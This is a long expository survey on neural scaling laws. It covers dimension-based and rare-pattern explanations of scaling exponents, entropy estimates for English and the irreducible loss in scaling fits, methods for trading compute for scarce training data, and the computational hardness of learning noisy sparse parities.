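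Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to training data. In a d-dimensional space, the distance from a new input to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the loss should again fall with an exponent of about 4/d. Their teacher experiments matched this, but they called the relationship "less clear" on standard image collections. Merging the 100 categories of one collection into fewer, broader ones left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images strongly affected it. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the inputs rather than the labels.

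These formulas describe how a particular kind of network improves, so they don't set a limit for all algorithms. An algorithm that described the same data with fewer dimensions would have a larger exponent. Sharma and Kaplan make this point, but they also cite evidence that LSTMs and transformers have similar exponents on text. That evidence is hard to reconcile with the later finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer's compute advantage grows as the target loss gets lower.

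### Tests since 2025

Recent tests give the dimension account limited support. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives an exponent for kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples. The exponent has the same form as Stone's, but with a measure of redundancy in the data in place of the number of dimensions, and the formula fits learning curves on synthetic data. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) compares fitted exponents with dimension-based predictions for transformers that use only some of their parts for each token. The two were similar in size, but the paper does not claim that they agree closely.

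Other work assumes the account without testing it. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) converts published exponents into dimensions with the formula 2/α, half what Sharma and Kaplan would get, and treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, accept 4/d and argue that data with more than 40 dimensions must have exponents below 0.1. At 0.1, halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources. They are right that total loss falls ever more slowly as it nears its floor, but halving it is the wrong target for language models. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.98 nats, of which 1.82 are irreducible, so no algorithm could halve it.

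Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) give the clearest counterexample in *Symmetry without a manifold*. They trained small networks on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The networks were trained on half of all pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. In the exact solution, the numbers are evenly spaced around a circle, so each has two equally near neighbours and the usual estimate of dimension is undefined. As the hidden layer grew from 8 to 128 units, the loss fell exponentially, and a power law fitted worse for all eight clock sizes. This is a toy task, and the experiment varied the network's width rather than the amount of data. Still, it suggests that slow power-law improvement need not apply to tasks governed by an exact rule.

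Cagnetta and colleagues explain the exponents for text by how correlations between tokens weaken with distance, rather than by dimension. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). Correlations estimated from P tokens have an error of about 1/√P, so a model can learn to use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If β were 1, reaching ten times further back would take 100 times as much text. The loss from ignoring everything further back falls as that distance to the power −γ, so the excess loss should fall as P^(−γ/(2β)). They measured γ as 0.325 for TinyStories, a set of simple generated stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents closely matched those of transformers trained on the same text.

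If this explanation holds at larger scales, the exponent is mostly a property of language, and a better architecture may not improve it much. But the explanation assumes that a model learns long-range dependence from correlations between pairs of tokens. A learner with better prior assumptions, or one that combined many weak clues, might need less text.

### Facts that a learner must observe

Rare patterns may also explain slow improvement. Suppose the frequency of the k-th most common pattern is proportional to k^(−t), so that a smaller t means more of the data consists of rare patterns. After D examples, a learner has typically seen about the first D^(1/t) patterns, those with a frequency above about 1/D. The rest have a combined frequency of order D^(−(t−1)/t), and the learner's error falls at that rate. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the same exponent, (t − 1)/t, and compares it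 with experiments at five values of t. At t = 1.3 the predicted exponent is 0.231 and the fitted exponent is 0.240, and at t = 2.1 they are 0.524 and 0.550. With an exponent of 0.231, halving the error takes about 20 times as much data.

An algorithm can learn from fewer examples if it can infer rare patterns from common ones. For example, a learner that has worked out the rule for modular addition doesn't need to see every sum. A learner can infer regular grammar, and facts that follow from other facts, in the same way. When rare patterns can't be inferred from common ones, the 1989 proof applies directly, because its rare inputs have labels that nothing else in the data predicts.

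A seven-digit telephone number chosen at random contains about 23 bits of information. A learner that has never seen it has a one in ten million chance of guessing it, and even Solomonoff's ideal learner would incur a log loss of about 23 bits, on average, the first time the number appeared. Building the number into the program avoids this loss only because someone else has already learned it.

This limit on data holds for every algorithm, but it may be fairly low. Suppose a language model had to know a billion unrelated facts, each 20 tokens long. Reading each fact once would take 20 billion tokens, about a seventieth of Chinchilla's training text. A learner that reads ordinary text at random needs far more, because common facts appear many times before rare ones appear at all. A developer who could select the right passages in advance would need much less text than that, provided the algorithm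 could learn a fact from a single reading.

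## The unpredictability of text as a floor on prediction error

Even an ideal learner could not predict ordinary prose perfectly, because at almost every word the writer could have continued in several ways. No amount of training text or computation removes that uncertainty, so the average loss of any language model has a floor above zero.

The floor provably holds for every algorithm, but its exact value is unknown. The figure most often used in work on scaling is extrapolated from a fitted curve, not measured. Models close to the floor are not necessarily close to the limit of their abilities, though some researchers argue that they must be.

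### Why no predictor can beat the entropy

Suppose the next word in a sentence is "tea" with probability 0.7 and "coffee" with probability 0.3. A predictor that gives exactly these probabilities has a surprise of 0.51 bits when the word is "tea" and 1.74 bits when it is "coffee", which averages 0.88 bits. A predictor that gives "tea" 0.9 averages 1.10 bits, because its surprise is much higher when the word is "coffee". One that gives each word 0.5 averages 1 bit. The 0.88 bits is the entropy of the choice, and every other pair of probabilities gives a higher average.

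The general proof is short. Let p be the true probability of each possible next token and q the probability the predictor gives it. The expected loss is then

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first sum on the right is the entropy, which depends only on the text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ p(q/p − 1) = Σ q − Σ p, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. The divergence is −Σ p ln(q/p), so it cannot be negative, and the expected loss cannot be lower than the entropy.

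On average, extra context cannot raise the uncertainty about the next character in a text, so this uncertainty falls or stays level as the context grows. It approaches a value called the entropy rate. At a rate of h bits per character, there are roughly 2^(hn) plausible texts of n characters. If text were a completely random sequence of 27 symbols (the letters and a space), h would be 4.75.

The theorem is about expected loss on text from a given source. A model that has memorised a book can predict it with almost no loss, so a fair measurement needs text the model has not seen.

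### Guessing and betting

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used a person as the predictor. The subject saw the start of a passage from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and guessed the next letter, trying again until the guess was right. With 100 letters of context, the subject guessed 80 out of 100 letters correctly on the first try and another 7 on the second.

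To derive an upper bound on the entropy of text, Shannon imagined that the person guessing each letter had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the number of tries each letter took, the twin could reconstruct the passage, so these numbers contain as much information as the text. If q_i is the share of letters that took i tries, the entropy is at most −Σ q_i log2 q_i. Shannon also derived a lower bound, Σ i(q_i − q_(i+1)) log2 i, which equals the entropy only if the possible next letters are always equally likely. With 100 letters of context, the upper bound was 1.3 bits per character and the lower bound was 0.6.

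Shannon's upper and lower bounds on the entropy of English both rest on 100 letters. The upper bound should fall steadily with more context, but his figure rises from 1.7 bits with 13 letters of context to 2.1 with 14, which must be sampling error. The lower bound holds strictly only for a subject who always guesses in the best order. Shannon thought, from rough calculations, that the bound was far enough below the true entropy to more than offset the effect of human mistakes.

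Counting guesses also loses information about how confident the subject was. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. Someone who spreads all their money over the symbols and puts a share b on the right one ends up with 27b times as much. The average number of doublings per symbol is therefore about 4.75 minus the gambler's average surprise in bits, which is the entropy estimate. If the money doubles 3.5 times per symbol, the estimate is 1.25 bits. In the long run the estimate can't fall below the true entropy, however good the gambler. The average surprise is also the log loss on which developers train language models.

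Twelve subjects who bet on the Jefferson biography produced estimates between 1.29 and 1.90 bits, and two who bet on longer passages from a psychology book produced 1.26 and 1.30. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) report these figures in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, which reviews the older experiments. They tried the betting method themselves but gave it up because most subjects abandoned the task.

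"Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk" (2019) repeated Shannon's guessing experiment with 683 people recruited online, who made 172,954 character predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to its analysis, an estimate of the entropy rate needs perhaps a thousand predictions at each context length to converge, ten times as many as Shannon had. The lowest upper bound observed directly was 1.41 bits per character, with about 70 characters of context. The final estimate of 1.22 bits depends on excluding the worst-performing half of the sessions and on extending a fitted curve to infinite context.

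*Entropy of Ukrainian* (Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. The team repeated the experiment in Ukrainian with 184 volunteers and obtained an upper bound of 1.20 bits after discarding the worst 65 per cent of sessions. The bound was 1.83 bits with no sessions discarded and 0.90 with 80 per cent discarded. Some trimming is reasonable, since a bored volunteer's results reveal little about the language, but no principle determines how much to trim. The agreement between 1.20 for Ukrainian and 1.22 for English is therefore weak evidence.

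### Language models as the predictor

People predict text rather poorly. Lavreniuk and colleagues also scored language models on the same news articles, which were published after the models' training data ended. The loss of the Gemma 3 models fell from 0.98 bits per character at 1 billion parameters to 0.72 at 27 billion, far below the human upper bound. The team suspects overfitting because the best scores come close to their human lower bound of 0.60. That is weak evidence, because the models could not have memorised articles that did not yet exist, and a lower bound computed from imperfect human guesses does not limit a better predictor.

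*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the loss of four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters as the context grew to about 10,000 characters. On web text, the loss kept falling over the whole range, and three of the four models agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. Shannon had interpreted his results as levelling off near 100 letters. The new curves don't rule out a 1990 conjecture that the entropy per character falls towards zero as the context lengthens, but they decline much more slowly than the conjecture's original form predicted. Loss on poetry was higher and seemed to level off.

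Other methods estimate entropy without people or language models. *Data Compression and Entropy Estimates by Non-sequential Recursive Pair Substitution* repeatedly replaces the most common pair of symbols in 150 megabytes of books with a new symbol. This gives about 1.8 bits per character directly, and 0.7 ± 0.2 after an extrapolation that the paper warns against taking too seriously. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) groups passages that lead to similar next letters and gets 0.77 bits for long English prose and 0.74 for prose written by GPT-5.

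### What the fitted constant measures

The irreducible loss E in DeepMind's 2022 scaling law was 1.69 nats per token, or 2.44 bits. Dividing by four characters per token gives 0.61 bits per character, almost exactly Shannon's lower bound. But the match relies on that divisor, and Scheibner and colleagues report between 3.6 and 4.8 characters per token, depending on the model's tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the kind of text. The table applies that range to the 2022 constant and to the corrected one.

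| Characters per token | E = 1.69 nats | E = 1.82 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 (poetry) | 0.68 bits per character | 0.73 |
| 4.0 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 4.8 (web text) | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Shannon's alphabet also left out digits, punctuation and capital letters, all of which a language model has to predict.

E is the loss at which the fitted curve would level off if extended forever, not a measured entropy. Besiroglu and colleagues read their data from a colour scale that stops at a loss of 2.00, and both estimates of E are below that. Their standard error of 0.03 is valid only if the formula has the right shape, and the 2022 estimate is about four standard errors from theirs.

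In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for text, which they fitted with a formula that has no constant term (Mlodozeniec and Frei, *Ambiguous Fits*, 2026). In that formula, the loss goes to zero as the model and data grow, which is almost certainly impossible for real text at any fixed context length. Henighan and colleagues included a constant the same year when they fitted images, video and other kinds of data.

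Over a modest range of compute, a power law with a floor is hard to tell apart from one without. One published curve gives the best loss at a compute budget of C FLOP as 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7 nats. A power law with no floor that matches this curve at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP differs from it by less than 1 per cent at 10^23. At 10^28 FLOP, the curve with the floor gives 1.75 nats and the one without gives 1.54. As compute grows without limit, the first approaches 1.7 and the second approaches zero.

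Even with the formula fixed, a wide range of constants can fit the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four published sets of training runs, including the one from Besiroglu's team, and searched for constants that fit at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When they extended each curve to 300 times the largest run, the fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of that spread reflects poor optimisation, since the standard fits missed the best possible score by 2 to 180 per cent. But better optimisation doesn't always remove the spread. On synthetic data, two fits within 1 per cent of the optimum still differed by a factor of 75.

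Developers built the formula to decide how to split a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. The uncertainty about E matters little for this purpose, because E is a constant and does not affect the best split. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the 2022 advice on the split holds up well.

The constant E also depends on the corpus. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 2.56 nats per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 925 stories from Reddit. That is about 0.9 bits per character at four characters per token, and well above the loss that the Chinchilla formula predicts for a model of the same size. Children's stories were easier to predict than the Reddit stories, and poetry was harder. Filtering the training text differently therefore changes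 E even if the algorithm stays the same.

E also includes any loss caused by the design of the models used in the fit. They could use only a limited amount of preceding text, and the curves from Scheibner and colleagues suggest that more of it would lower the loss further. So E is a floor for one family of models on one corpus, and the true entropy could well be lower.

### From a floor on loss to a ceiling on ability

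About 13 per cent of Chinchilla's predicted loss lies above the floor with the 2022 constants, and 8 per cent with the corrected constants. These small shares do not necessarily mean that language models were already close to perfect in 2022.

By the same measure, even a small model is already most of the way to the floor. With 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.53 nats, of which 28 per cent lies above the floor. Most of the loss at any size comes from choices that were open to the writer, such as whether to use "big" or "large". Predicting those choices better is impossible and would be of little use.

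Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, make a more careful version of the argument. They compare a developer whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000, and assume that both benefit from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. Under their formula, which is the compute curve used above, the gap in loss peaks at about 0.20 nats after a little over three years. After ten years the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much and is only 0.09 nats ahead. They suggest that most capabilities improve steadily as loss falls, so capabilities should converge too.

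This claim is sound for average prediction of a fixed body of text, but their evidence that it extends to ability is weaker. They fit scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to an S-shaped function of loss that flattens at 80 per cent. The scores of any two models that approach the top of such a curve must converge, even if one model can do things the other can't. They acknowledge that scores may converge because the test is narrow.

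The same analysis also gives the amount of human text an ideal judge would have to read to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. This is about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in loss, so a narrower gap requires more text. A gap of 0.09 nats takes about 30 tokens, and even 0.01 takes about 265, less than a page. On the corrected constants, an ideal judge could tell Chinchilla from a perfect predictor after about 17 tokens. A human judge would need more text, which the analysis allows for with a slowdown factor, but models separated by a small gap in loss are clearly still distinguishable.

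An average over all tokens also hides which tokens require skill to predict. Scheibner and colleagues found that as the context grows, a rising share of tokens becomes almost perfectly predictable. Others are open choices that nobody could predict. Skill matters for the rest, such as the answer at the end of a line of arithmetic, where a good prediction requires knowing the rules. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and mastering it saves 3 nats each time. The average loss then falls by 0.0003 nats. A hundred such skills would lower it by 0.03 nats, which is no more than the standard error on E.

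Small differences can also compound. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task in 37 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes it in 90 per cent. In contests, the stronger side can steer towards situations that its opponent handles badly, so a slight advantage can decide most games. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson raise this objection to their own conclusion, but add that returns may diminish again as players approach perfect play.

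The argument is weakest for systems whose training goes beyond predicting text. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards the model for results, such as a correct answer or a won game. A perfect predictor of human chess moves would play like the people it predicts, including their blunders. Training a model to win does not reward it for copying those blunders, and the entropy of human moves does not limit how well it plays. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are uncertain whether their model applies to reinforcement learning, or to training on data that a model generates for itself.

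### The cost of getting close to the floor

A floor on loss also doesn't limit training efficiency, because it doesn't determine how much compute a learner needs to reach any loss above it. With the corrected constants and the best split between parameters and tokens, halving the excess loss takes about 50 times as much compute. An algorithm that halved both penalty terms in the formula would therefore reach any target loss above E with about one-fiftieth of the compute, without changing E. The entropy theorem doesn't limit how far those terms can shrink.

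Shannon entropy also assumes a predictor with unlimited computation. Suppose a document multiplies two 20-digit numbers and gives the product. The two numbers determine every digit of the product, so its entropy given the preceding text is zero, but a model that cannot multiply will have a loss of about 130 bits on it. Takahashi and Hayashi describe a measure that accounts for limited computation. It uses the program that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and the bits it leaves unexplained, among programs that stay within set limits on running time, memory or training. Raising those limits can reveal structure in some of what looked like noise. The floor for a learner with limited compute is therefore higher than the entropy, by an amount that depends on which patterns in the text take a lot of computation to find.

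## How far extra compute can replace training data

The scaling law has one penalty for a model's limited size and another for its limited training text, so a developer who is short of text can compensate with a larger model. According to the formula, however, even an unlimited number of parameters would cut the tokens needed by a factor of only seven to nine. Developers can also use compute to get more from a fixed body of text, for example by training on it repeatedly or having a model rephrase it.

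### The saving from unlimited parameters

Suppose a developer has split a compute budget in the best possible way between N parameters and D tokens. Using 1 per cent more parameters and 1 per cent fewer tokens leaves the cost, 6ND, unchanged. The size penalty then falls by about a per cent of itself, and the data penalty rises by about b per cent of itself. At the best split these two changes must cancel, so

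a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size penalty is therefore b/a times the data penalty, and the total loss above the floor is (1 + b/a) times the data penalty. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can then grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss is back where it started. Since that penalty is proportional to D^(−b), the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of

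(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the 2022 constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the formula implies that unlimited compute cuts the data needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 8.5 compared with compute-optimal training. The corrected constants, 0.35 and 0.37, give 7.0. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to their own models and got exponents of 0.283 and 0.435, which also give 8.5. Varying both exponents within their 95 per cent ranges gives factors from about 6 to 13.

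The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, uses the 2022 constants to put the factor at about ten, a fair rounding of 8.5. He uses it to argue that larger models alone cannot explain why people learn from so much less text.

The result doesn't depend on A, B or D, so the saving in training data is the same at every scale. Most of that saving takes a lot of extra compute. The table uses the corrected constants and starts from the best split.

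| Tokens divided by | Parameters multiplied by | Training compute multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 67 | 13 |
| 6 | 540 | 91 |
| 7 | practically unlimited | practically unlimited |

Halving the data is cheap, but the last part of the saving is out of reach for any real developer.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the formula's form still holds far outside the range of models it was fitted to. Because the formula adds the two penalties, it implies that extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million tokens, using the number of passes over the data that worked best. The benefit of extra text grew with model size, presumably because a small model lacks the capacity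 to use it.

Xu and colleagues prefer formulas in which model size and data jointly limit performance. One of these, the quanta law, treats training as learning a long list of skills, where size and data both limit how many a model can learn. Repeating the calculation above with the quanta law gives a 2- to 2.7-fold saving, whatever the exponent. Their own formula fits their runs better and has an extra constant that can change this number. The runs were small and made many passes over the data, so they don't refute the additive formula for ordinary training, but they do show that the factor of 7 to 8.5 depends heavily on the formula's shape. A smaller saving would strengthen Patel's argument.

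The calculation also assumes that the model reads each token once and that its architecture and training method stay the same. Changing the training method matters a great deal.

### Training without a compute limit

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss can go when data are fixed and compute is unlimited. They note that compute for pre-training, the initial training on general text, grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent. For most experiments they fixed the data at 200 million tokens of web text.

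The baseline, called the "standard recipe", used larger models and repeated passes over the text with the usual settings. Both eventually hurt performance. After too many passes, a 300-million-parameter model's loss on new text began to rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The models were overfitting, which means they learned accidental details of their training text that don't carry over to other text.

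The first remedy was regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage overfitting. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if training on the data keeps moving it away from zero. Developers usually set its strength to 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was 3.2. Once the team tuned it together with the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, larger models were always better, even at 140 times the usual number of parameters per token. The fitted loss curve levels off at 3.43 nats, compared with 3.75 for the standard recipe.

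The second remedy was an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. Each member trains on the same text but starts from different random parameters and sees the text in a different order, so the members make partly different errors. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43 nats, the limit that a single model approaches as its size grows. Ensembles worked best when each member overfitted a little, with more passes over the text and less weight decay than would be best for a single model. The estimated limit for an ensemble with unlimited members of unlimited size is 3.17 nats.

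Kim and colleagues convert these losses into data efficiency, which is how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to do as well. The limits correspond to 2.29 for regularisation alone and 5.17 with ensembles. No one can train a model at either limit, so the figures for models the team trained are firmer. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters reached 2.09, and an ensemble of five reached 3.75.

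If each of the ensemble's five models made 16 passes over the training data, as the team's rule for ensembles implies, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. A single pass over the same tokens with a model sized by Chinchilla's proportions would take about 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times less.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to use, because every member has to run for each prediction. Distillation reduces the compute needed by training one model, the student, on text that another model or an ensemble generates. Kim and colleagues mixed text from an ensemble of eight with the original 200 million tokens and trained a 300-million-parameter student on the mixture. It reached a loss of 3.36 nats, against 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of the student's size, so it kept 83 per cent of the gain. Even a student taught by one model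 of its own size beat its teacher. The teacher had seen only the same text, so the student can't have gained new information about the world and must have made better use of what the text contained.

The paper's 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency on mathematical text is probably overstated. An ensemble of eight copies of an existing 3-billion-parameter model, each trained further on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on all 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent, but it used default settings. On the smaller dataset, just reducing the batch size, the amount of text processed between parameter updates, raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. A well-tuned run on the full dataset would probably have narrowed the gap.

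### Reading the same text again

The simplest way to substitute compute for data is to train on the same data repeatedly. Qin and colleagues measured the value of a repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one by training models of 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion distinct tokens, with up to 64 passes. The value of repetition levelled off, and however many passes a model makes, D tokens are worth at most D(1 + R) fresh ones, where R depends on the size of the model and the dataset.

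In the fit, R depends almost entirely on the size of the dataset and falls by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase. For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion tokens, R is about 4, so endless repetition helps about as much as adding fresh text equal to four times the dataset. For Chinchilla's size and dataset, R is only about 0.5. That figure extrapolates more than a hundredfold beyond the largest model in the fit, and the exponents have wide error ranges, but it is clear enough that repetition helps least when the dataset is already large.

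Poorly chosen hyperparameters can make repeated passes over the same data look less useful than they are. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found that on 100 million tokens, an earlier method with fixed weight decay reached its lowest loss at about 10^19 FLOP and got worse with more compute. They fitted rules that raise weight decay as the model and the number of passes grow, and lower it as the dataset grows. They also allowed compute to be used for ensembles. Their loss was 3.27 nats at 10^19 FLOP, compared with 3.35 for the earlier method, and fell below 3.20 at 10^20.

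Beyond a certain amount of compute, their best plan stops increasing the model's size and the number of passes over the data, and uses the rest to train more ensemble members. With 100 million tokens, a second member becomes worthwhile at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP. With Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the same rule gives about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so the Chinchilla figure is only a rough guide, but it may explain why developers with plentiful text have had little reason to train ensembles.

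Xu and colleagues reuse text in another way, by training a model on each passage both as written and with random tokens hidden, which makes the passage harder to memorise. When added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text.

### Choosing which examples to read

Most of a random web page repeats what a trained model has already learned. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) argued that this redundancy is why loss falls so slowly as data is added, and showed in theory that loss could fall faster than a power law if the training examples were well chosen. The best choice is to keep the hard examples when data is plentiful and the easy ones when it is scarce.

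To beat a power law, the learner has to keep a smaller and smaller fraction of the examples as the pool grows, because always keeping half would change the token count only by a factor of two. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, a 2023 reply to the theory, tested practical methods that score each example and use the scores to decide which to keep. It reports that these methods fail when they keep about 30 per cent of the data or less, which is the range where a better-than-power-law curve would have to appear. The result covers only selection by score, so a better selection rule might still achieve what the theory predicts.

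Selection also differs from the other methods here because it saves training compute instead of data. A developer must already have the whole pool before choosing from it, so selection does not help a developer who has run out of text.

### Rewriting the text

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, a follow-up to their 2025 paper, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an outside language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to rewrite training documents. It rewrote each document in the same kind of 200-million-token dataset up to 32 times, in the style of an encyclopaedia. Training a 300-million-parameter model on the originals and the rewrites lowered its loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41 nats, a data efficiency of 1.48. Joining all versions of a document into one long document raised the data efficiency to 1.64.

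The best result, 1.80, came from adding inferred reasoning. The team split each document at several points, asked Llama to write out the reasoning that leads from the text before each split to the text after it, and inserted this reasoning into the document. A person reading a terse proof works out the missing steps in a similar way. The team mentions that an earlier attempt by Ruan and colleagues (2025) found no such improvement in loss on mathematical web text.

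Llama learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from knowledge in its training data. The team notes that the gain was larger for a student five times the size, which should have had less to learn from Llama, and that models in other work have improved by training on their own rephrasings. Llama's extra knowledge is therefore less likely to explain the whole gain. A decisive test would use a generator trained only on the same 200 million tokens, but the team considered one too expensive to build at a useful quality.

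*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a larger gain. For a 400-million-parameter model trained on a tenth of the usual data, its synthetic text was worth 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition and 3.0 times as many as a leading rephrasing method. These ratios and those of Kim and colleagues have different baselines, so they should not be multiplied together.

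Qin and colleagues are more pessimistic about rephrasing. In their fit, it loses value even faster than repetition does as the dataset grows, and they expect it to be ineffective for models of 7 billion parameters or more. This is compatible with the finding that larger students gain more. That comparison held the dataset fixed, and for a fixed dataset Qin and colleagues' formula also gives larger models a slightly higher ceiling.

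Rewriting can't supply a fact that neither the text nor the generator contains, such as an unlisted telephone number. Reinforcement learning can overcome this limit when a program can check answers, because the checker supplies information the text lacked. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to find good data. He adds that the model must already have some chance of producing a correct answer, and that training can take hundreds or thousands of attempts per task.

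### A constant factor or a different exponent

These savings grow with scale if they come from raising the exponent b in the data penalty, but remain a constant factor if they come from lowering B. With an exponent of 0.24, lowering B by 30 per cent cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 4.4 at every scale. If a learner with an exponent of 0.30 starts level with one at 0.24 and then trains on a thousand times more data, the 0.24 learner needs 5.6 times as many tokens to match it. After a millionfold increase, it needs 32 times as many.

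The best direct evidence suggests that extra compute improves data efficiency by a constant factor. Kim and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The loss curves for the standard recipe, regularisation and ensembles all had exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and levelled off at similar values, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. If these results hold more generally, the gain from ensembles would stay near fivefold for any amount of data.

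That evidence covers only an eightfold range, with four points for each curve, and most of the points are extrapolations. The exponent also depends on the choice of floor. Xu and colleagues' curve for strongly regularised models has an exponent of only 0.125, but its floor of 0.31 nats is implausibly low for web text. An improvement of a few hundredths in the exponent could easily go unnoticed in such fits.

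The gain from repetition and rephrasing seems to shrink with scale, which is worse than a constant gain. The 2026 results on joined documents and inserted reasoning come from a single dataset size, so they can't show whether these methods change the scaling exponent. Selection could change the exponent in theory, but the score-based methods did not. Enlarging the model during training might also change it. Baron and colleagues suggest this for future work and cite a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues on how such changes influence scaling exponents, so it would be premature to treat the exponent as fixed.

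## Learning problems for which no fast algorithm is known

For some learning problems, a few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the answer, but every known algorithm takes far too long to find it. Theorists call this a gap between statistical and computational limits.

### Hidden parities

*Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard example as a light bulb with n switches, only k of which work. Flipping a working switch changes the light, whatever the positions of the others. The learner sees random settings of the switches, each with the state of the light, and has to find the k that work. Mathematically, the label is the parity of k hidden bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise.

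With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets of working switches. By the earlier counting argument, about 44 clean examples are enough to identify the right set. If noise flips 10 per cent of the labels, each label carries at most 0.53 bits, and about 83 examples are needed.

Finding the set is much harder, because a guess with nine of the ten switches right and one wrong predicts the light correctly exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. So the learner can't improve a guess step by step, and the obvious alternative is to test the sets one at a time. A large computer could do that for 100 switches. With 1,000 switches, 20 of them working, there are 3.4 × 10^41 sets, although 138 clean examples or about 260 noisy ones are still enough to identify the right one.

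### Clean labels and Gaussian elimination

When every label is correct, a fast algorithm can find the working switches. Each switch gets an unknown that is 1 if the switch works and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation in which the unknowns of the switches that are on add up to an odd number if the light is on and an even number if it is off. Slightly more than 100 random examples almost always contain 100 independent equations. Gaussian elimination solves these by adding equations together until each contains a single unknown. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives the running time of Gaussian elimination as order md² for m examples of d bits, or about a million bit operations for 100 switches.

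Even without noise, the fast method needs more than twice the minimum of 44 examples. With only 44 equations, 56 unknowns remain free and about 7 × 10^16 solutions fit, so the learner still has to find the one with just ten working switches. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) proves that finding a sparse parity that fits a given dataset is hard in the worst case, unless a well-studied problem about graphs has a fast solution.

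### What noise does

Noise defeats elimination because every added equation brings its own chance of error. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, prove that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s

Isolating one of 100 unknowns typically means adding together about 50 equations. If each equation has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the result is right 50.0007 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

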